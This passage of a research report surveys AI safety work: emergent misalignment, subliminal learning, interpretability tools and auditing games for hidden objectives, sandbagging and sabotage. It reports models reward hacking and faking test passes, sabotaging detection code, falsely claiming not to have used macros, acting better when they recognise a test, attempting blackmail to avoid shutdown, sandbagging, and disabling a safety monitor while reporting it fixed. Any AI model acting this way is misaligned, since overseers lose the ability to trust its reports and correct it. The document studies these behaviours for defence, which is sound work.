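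In one control experiment, the team kept the flawed code but changed the request so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security class. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. From the original dataset, the model had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that slips flaws into people's code. A reviewer checking the code line by line would have found the same flaws in both datasets.

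In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would not have revealed the problem. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the real results as very surprising. This is fairly direct evidence that experts could not predict the effect of training on a small, fully known dataset.

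*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) came closer to practice than experiments that train a model on sabotaged code, which critics could object no sensible company would do. The researchers, who work mainly at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's real reinforcement learning. Some of these tasks allowed reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the work. For example, a program can exit early in a way that makes the tests appear to pass. The researchers first gave a pretrained model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on tasks where they knew the tricks would work.

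At about the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in other areas. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer that tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

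The most striking remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training. The effect of inoculation prompting fits the control experiment with the security class, because in both cases the same conduct did less harm once the model had an innocent reason for it. The explanation of one surprise thus helped people deal with the next, which is real progress, although the remedy came only after the surprise. The experiment also used documents describing the tricks, so it is hard to say how often the same thing would happen without them.

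Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not reliably prevent this kind of spread when Tice and colleagues later gave their models narrowly harmful training.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Microsoft AI's principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" implies that a model trained on another model's outputs may pick up things its new owner doesn't want. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger version of this than any in Microsoft's argument.

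Researchers instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't plain numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. They also generated lists with a model that had been made misaligned by training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on these lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions. Reading the lists does not reveal the trait, so a content filter cannot detect it.

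The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student were different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began training from the same parameters. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from parameters *θ₀*, and the teacher moves a small distance *ε* in some direction *Δ*, for example towards loving owls. For any inputs, its outputs change by about *εJΔ*, where *J* is the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, it moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*JΔ*. Comparing this with the teacher's own direction gives

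$$\Delta \cdot (J^{\top} J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, whatever the inputs were, so imitating the teacher on number lists never moves the student away from the teacher's change and nearly always moves it partly towards that change. A student that starts from different parameters has a different table, *J′*, and moves in a direction that depends on both tables, so a positive result is no longer guaranteed. The proof covers only a single small step, so evidence that the claim holds for real fine-tuning has to come from the experiments.

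This supports part of Microsoft's case. A developer that trains on a model's outputs should know which model produced them and what that model was like, because inspecting the outputs isn't enough. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on text from a closely related model is exposed to this problem.

The experiments give a good reason to keep records of where training data came from, but hardly any reason to think that a model becomes easier to steer when every teacher belongs to the same company. Microsoft objects to using *other companies'* models as teachers, but those normally start from different parameters than the student, and the hidden transfer of habits is then mostly absent. Self-distillation, which Microsoft uses, is more exposed to this transfer whenever teacher and student come from the same base model. Students can still copy habits from another company's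 model when the text openly displays them, but a developer can look for those in the text.

### Which methods need full-cycle control

The clearest reason to control training from the first step is to keep a model from learning a subject, such as virology. Text has to be filtered before the model trains on it, and protections added later have been much easier to undo. A company can instead download a model whose developer filtered the data (O'Brien and colleagues released theirs), but then it has to trust that developer's account of the filtering. When *Deep Ignorance* was published, several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

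Adding good examples requires much less control, since a competent team could do it with someone else's base model. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training on the finished base model. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout.

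Goodfire likewise expects its approach to bring most of its early benefit in post-training, where anyone with the parameters can apply it. Inoculation prompting requires only control over the reinforcement learning. A customer can change a model's character by accident without even having the parameters, as happened when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service.

Only a full-cycle developer can easily repeat these comparisons at full size. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which a well-funded non-profit could provide. But those models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and only Moonshot could train Kimi with and without the hacking material. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same kind of comparison.

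## Experiments on reading and editing a trained model's parameters

A company that downloads a model, like an outside auditor, has to learn what it can from the finished parameters. Since no parameter means anything on its own, researchers mostly study the model's activations as it processes text. For each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. The model is made of layers, and each layer takes the list as input and adds to it. In most interpretability methods, researchers try to work out what information the list contains between layers, or change the list and observe how the model behaves.

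### Probes and steering vectors

A probe, the simplest of these methods, is a classifier trained on a model's activations to predict whether the input has some feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without the feature, records the activations at one layer, and looks for the direction that best separates the two groups.

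Suppose a layer had only two numbers instead of thousands, and a researcher wanted to detect harmful requests. Two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), which average (6, 2). Two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 5), which average (2, 4). The difference between the averages is the vector *d* = (4, −2), and the point midway between them is (4, 3). The probe scores any new activation *h* = (*h₁*, *h₂*) by how far it lies from the midpoint in the direction of *d*:

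$$s(h) = 4(h_1 - 4) - 2(h_2 - 3)$$

A new request with the activation (5, 2) scores 4 + 2 = 6. This is above zero, so the probe classes the request as harmful. Researchers often fit the multipliers with an optimiser rather than taking averages, but the score is calculated the same way. The calculation is small enough that a company can run a probe on every conversation.

A probe can easily learn the wrong property. If all the harmful examples were longer than the harmless ones, the probe might measure length instead of harmfulness. Even a probe that measures harmfulness correctly shows only that the activations contain this information, and the model may not use it.

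Steering tests whether the model uses this direction. The researcher subtracts *d* from (5, 2), which gives (1, 4), and runs the later layers on the result. The new activation scores −14, well inside the harmless range. If the later layers rely on this direction when the model refuses a request, the model should now comply. If it still refuses, the refusal depends on something else. An engineer can make the change permanent by writing the vector into the parameters as a fixed amount that the layer always adds.

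Steering has already helped show that a safety test result was misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a vector for this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The rate in real use may not be 8%, because subtracting the vector removed only part of the recognition and may have changed other things too. But the 0% result was clearly misleading, which would have been harder to show for someone who could only send prompts.

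### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts a researcher chooses to look for, so researchers developed sparse autoencoders to list a model's concepts without naming them in advance. This is hard because a model seems to represent many more concepts than a layer has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept is represented by a direction, and these directions overlap but interfere little as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

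A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts an activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

*W₁*, *W₂*, *b₁* and *b₂* are the autoencoder's own parameters. In a common version, training adjusts them to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

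The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises a large total across the entries of *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Each activation then becomes a sum of a few directions, which researchers call features. They name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts are all about Paris, they label it "Paris".

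Researchers can test whether the list is complete by replacing the model's real activation with the reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at a single layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, made the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The features therefore left out much of what the model used. Bushnaq added that many people had overlooked this because papers reported the rise in loss on a scale that made it look small.

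DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested them on practical tasks. The team had expected a classifier using a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. In experiments it published in 2025, on detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the ordinary probes did better. Attempts to use the features to remove a model's knowledge of a subject also went poorly. The team concluded that it had been wrong to measure progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations from a given number of features, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough for any purpose. It still thinks autoencoders are useful for discovering things that researchers weren't looking for. That seems reasonable, since a general-purpose set of features would probably not outperform a probe on the one task the probe was trained for.

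### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features does not explain how they lead to an answer. In circuit tracing, researchers estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's score *y* for the token it chose. A common estimate multiplies the feature's activation by a gradient, this time of the score as the feature rises:

$$\text{contribution of feature } i \;\approx\; f_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

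A feature's estimated contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient, so an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. Researchers apply the same calculation to the earlier features that influenced this one, and draw the strongest links as a graph. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and removing a feature is a large change. Researchers therefore suppress the important features in the real model and check whether its answer changes as expected from the graph.

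Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of early results, describes a case where reading a model's features led to an edit that worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they turned attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, as the explanation predicted. Reading and steering therefore support each other in this case, though a two-choice question is about the simplest test of whether a model withholds information.

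### Turning activations into words

The Jacobian lens is a quicker way to read a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers compute this table for the effect of an intermediate layer on the model's final output, at many positions in ordinary text, and average the results. Multiplying a new activation by the averaged table gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens indicate which concepts the layer holds. For example, if the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a researcher would look for "Texas" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

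Some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes a newer version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, computes a table for each, and learns which clusters to discard. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But it is still one fixed table per layer, and its output is a list of single tokens, which express a thought like "the user may be testing me" poorly.

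Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. The first, a verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description. The second, a reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor succeeds. Before this, the researchers taught both copies with summaries that another Claude model had written, because otherwise the verbaliser produced nonsense. They measured success as

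$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. A verbaliser could in principle use a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In tests for such a code, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

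The descriptions revealed some things that the models had not written down. When Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos Preview, one programming task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader and meant the line to mislead the grader, but its written output contained no such reasoning.

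In another test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers took these references as a sign that it had registered the conflict, not that it planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the calculator, and a circuit trace confirmed this. At present, the best way to use the descriptions is probably to form a hypothesis quickly and then test it with a slower method.

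The descriptions need such testing because they often contain false details. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a famous chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens. These checks compare claims with the text the model was reading, so they cannot test claims about what the model believed or intended. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to detect.

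The researchers checked the descriptions indirectly, by changing situations in ways that should make a model more or less likely to think it was in a test. The descriptions changed as expected. For example, references to tests were more common in evaluations than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This supports using the descriptions as a measure across many conversations, but it is weaker evidence for any single sentence about what a model was thinking.

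*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) avoids part of this problem by training a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction. The reader has to work out what the examples have in common, but anyone can run them through the original model and measure whether they activate the direction. On an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba, these examples matched unfamiliar activations better than descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did.

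### When steering fails

Researchers usually rely on labels to choose which features to steer, but labels can be misleading. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of its active features responded to texts about green and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature affected later features that deal with web colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

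They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. The score was 0 if it always put the right feature first and 1 if it always put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Given the words each feature promoted and the later features it influenced as well, it improved to 0.355. Even with all this information, researchers mostly have to try each edit to find out what it does.

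The team found several features related to desperation and boosted each one in a safety test where an AI system could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses, and only one of the features made it attempt blackmail when boosted. An auditor who had tried one of the others would have wrongly concluded that desperation had no effect on this behaviour.

Edits through natural language autoencoders often fail too. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the descriptions showed it planning to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. The researchers suggest that the plan may have most of its effect at another layer, or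 be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was inaccurate. In any of these cases, the edit could fail even if the description were true, so a failed edit is not strong evidence against an explanation. A backup mechanism could also hide the edit's effect.

### Why two leading teams changed course

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real aim and give a clear result. The team doesn't rule out fuller explanations with more time and investment. But it thinks the field achieved all its practical successes with very incomplete understanding, and its leading example is the 8% result for Sonnet 4.5.

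Some researchers thought this was a mistake. One commenter on the announcement argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and that a team that judges them against less demanding black-box methods will keep whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This complaint has some merit, because a steering vector that improves a test score can be nearly as mysterious as the behaviour it changes. But a fair reply is that DeepMind's team was pursuing understanding during its year with autoencoders and could not tell how much it had gained.

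Anthropic's team followed a year later, and Lindsey gives practical reasons. Companies have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, and interpretability is a natural way to look for an answer.

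Explaining the mechanisms completely had also proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for some monitors on its live services, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is informative because Lindsey's team works inside the developer, with access to the parameters, the training records and the people who made the model.

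### The case that neurons are already legible

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a much more hopeful essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on the neuron, the most obvious unit of a network. In a language model, a neuron is a single unit within a layer, and it produces one number for each token. Early studies found neurons that appeared to do several unrelated jobs. In one image model, for example, a well-known neuron fired for cats' faces but also for car bonnets and grilles. The superposition hypothesis explained why, and it implied that researchers had to untangle the network with a tool like a sparse autoencoder before they could study it.

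Cammarata worked on some of the research that led to this view and now thinks its interpretation of the evidence was wrong. The research studied the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

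The evidence from language models is similar. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a tiny model for how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0 out of 14. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's recent audits of Qwen3-32B, which used better tools, classified about 90% of "neuron poles" as having one main function. A neuron's positive and negative activations are separate poles because they can mean different things. About 7% of poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many that seemed to mix several ideas had developed step by step from one. For example, one neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

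A month later, Goodfire published the technical support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different Qwen model, a mixture of experts. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the active experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison was random text. When the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard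 to do if the description were vague.

Researchers elsewhere have found support for parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that neurons describe a model as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and built a circuit-tracing method on neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the model's output rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in an open-weight Llama model fired for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it added "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

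The replies mostly dispute how much can be concluded from the result. The research group inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model and left untouched an expert that is always switched on. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The group then tested 23 open-weight models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In every family of ordinary models, bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number they needed still rose.

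| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If 2% to 4% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audits of Qwen, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons would be active on each token. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, an analyst would still have to explain how 286,000 of them interact. Bushnaq's earlier warning about sparse autoencoders also applies here, since a 2.9% rise in loss may represent more lost ability than it seems to.

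In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is meant to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so how impressive a result is depends on the texts used to test it. The post proposes harder cases, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and attempts to get around safety training. It also suggests that an explanation should predict more than a person could by reading the prompt. Goodfire's 95% figure does not meet that standard, because a person can easily tell a passage about Colorado from random text.

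Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and warns against relying on a single number. Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Still, the main evidence comes from open-weight models, so critics can check it, and some already have. The claim that most neurons have a readable role looks reasonably strong, but it does not yet let anyone predict what a whole model will do, which oversight requires.

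### What the parameters allow anyone to do

Most of the experiments in the neuron dispute used models that the researchers had not trained. Goodfire and Feng, for example, both used Qwen, which neither of them made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open-weight models, and the code for the J++ lens is also public. A competent team can therefore download a model and build probes, trace circuits and steer it about as well as the developer could. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata believes, outsiders gain even more, because they do not have to train a second network to interpret the first.

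Outsiders can use these methods to test a developer's claims about its model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about computer security. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They also found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

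Outsiders don't have access to the parameters of closed models, so they can't repeat Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings about neurons apply to their unpublished architectures. A regulator could give auditors access to the parameters without anyone changing how the model was trained.

### What full-cycle control adds

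A full-cycle developer can trace an explanation to its cause in the data. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word probably didn't cause the switch. The model seemed to keep treating the user as someone whose first language was not English.

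Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. Anyone with the checkpoint and the tools could have formed this suspicion, but confirming it and correcting the source required access to the data. The case is good evidence for Microsoft's argument that a developer needs to know its model's origins, although Anthropic discovered the problem from the model's behaviour rather than from its own records, and had to work backwards.

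Comparing checkpoints can narrow such a search by showing when a behaviour or a neuron's role first appeared. Cammarata's account of how neurons branch out depends on watching them during training. An outsider can make a coarser comparison if the developer publishes both the base model and the finished one. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, which helped them find behaviours that other researchers had planted in the fine-tuned models. If a behaviour arose during pretraining, both versions may have it, and an investigator would need earlier checkpoints like OLMo's.

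Choosing a more legible architecture is harder from outside. OpenAI tried this in November 2025 by training small language models with nearly all their parameters forced to zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, and the researchers could isolate small, understandable circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Sparser connections also made the models less capable for their size. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and legibility, but the researchers had trouble keeping them legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

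InceptionV1 is a more encouraging precedent because the changes that made it legible were introduced to make networks learn better. If such changes also make language models legible, developers may not have to give up capability for legibility, and anyone who downloads the model will benefit from its legibility too. But no developer has yet shown that it can design a leading language model to be legible and thereby predict its behaviour better.

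## Auditing experiments in which the right answer is known

When researchers explain why a real model did something, they have no known right answer to check the explanation against. If a developer looks for hidden faults and finds none, it can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the method is weak. Researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have some property, such as a secret goal, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers can then score each team's answer. They can also test how much access to the parameters helps by giving it to one team and letting another only send prompts.

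Researchers call these doctored models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The results are useful only if the doctored models are similar enough to the models they stand in for.

### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditing game that later ones build on. The model in this game had a secret goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning, and it exploited their biases. It did not admit this when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open copy of the model, which other researchers gave the same goal by training it on artificial documents and demonstrations. The copy acquired dozens of habits that all served the goal.

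*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the result to differences in access. A team with the parameters and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts did not. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one method teams used was to inspect which features were active inside the model, using sparse autoencoders.

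Features can suggest that a model is preoccupied with graders, but they don't show where that preoccupation came from. A team with the training data can search it for texts on the suspected subject and read them, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude kept answering English speakers in Russian. Here some of the training consisted of documents that described the behaviour in plain language, so a team that searched well could read about it. The team that failed lacked both the parameters and the data, so the game can't show how much each contributed. A goal that arose by accident would be harder to trace, since no document in the training data would describe it.

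People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. One of its tests was the same hidden-goal game. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

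### Telling harmful models from harmless ones

A method that flags every model is useless, but an auditing game can reveal this flaw only if it includes harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one is able to, and a model that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills could pass as safe. A team largely from AISI, the British body that later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, prepared three harmless models and two that underperformed on some tests.

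The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internals, but they classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and on prompts meant to draw out a model's full ability, and the harmless models often looked suspicious. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to judge when to trust them.

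In a second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score was weak evidence of sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. They could remove sandbagging more reliably than they could detect it, which might be enough for a developer who only wants an accurate test score. But Taylor and colleagues warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals.

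Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier task. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three were trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade detection, and two were harmless. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally does this review for Anthropic's releases had two hours to reach a verdict. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

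The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost that evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of conversations, because even the harmless models occasionally misbehaved. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

These saboteurs misbehaved mostly in Anthropic's internal work, though some sabotage also occurred in other coding work, which made the task easier. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would struggle to identify such models without data from the internal setting. Anthropic has records of how its staff use Claude, which an outside auditor normally lacks.

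### Fifty-six models and many tools

To compare auditing tools, researchers need many models with different faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows its results with some of the additional tools.

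| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper supplies the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model while a steering vector pushes it towards honesty | 22.3% |

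The three best tools don't require anyone to read activations, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. Without the helper, the agent had to think of the inputs itself, and the same three tools did no better than chat.

One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic will not see it. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked there, and the agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models. Internal methods did not help with this behaviour, but they did help with another, scepticism of AI regulation. On one model with that behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with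 an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Supplying the first words of the model's answers, without internal methods, worked in 15.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or altered activations raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models with the stronger training. No tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

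Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A tool may therefore have scored low because the agent using it was weak. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was far from the best model available by late 2026.

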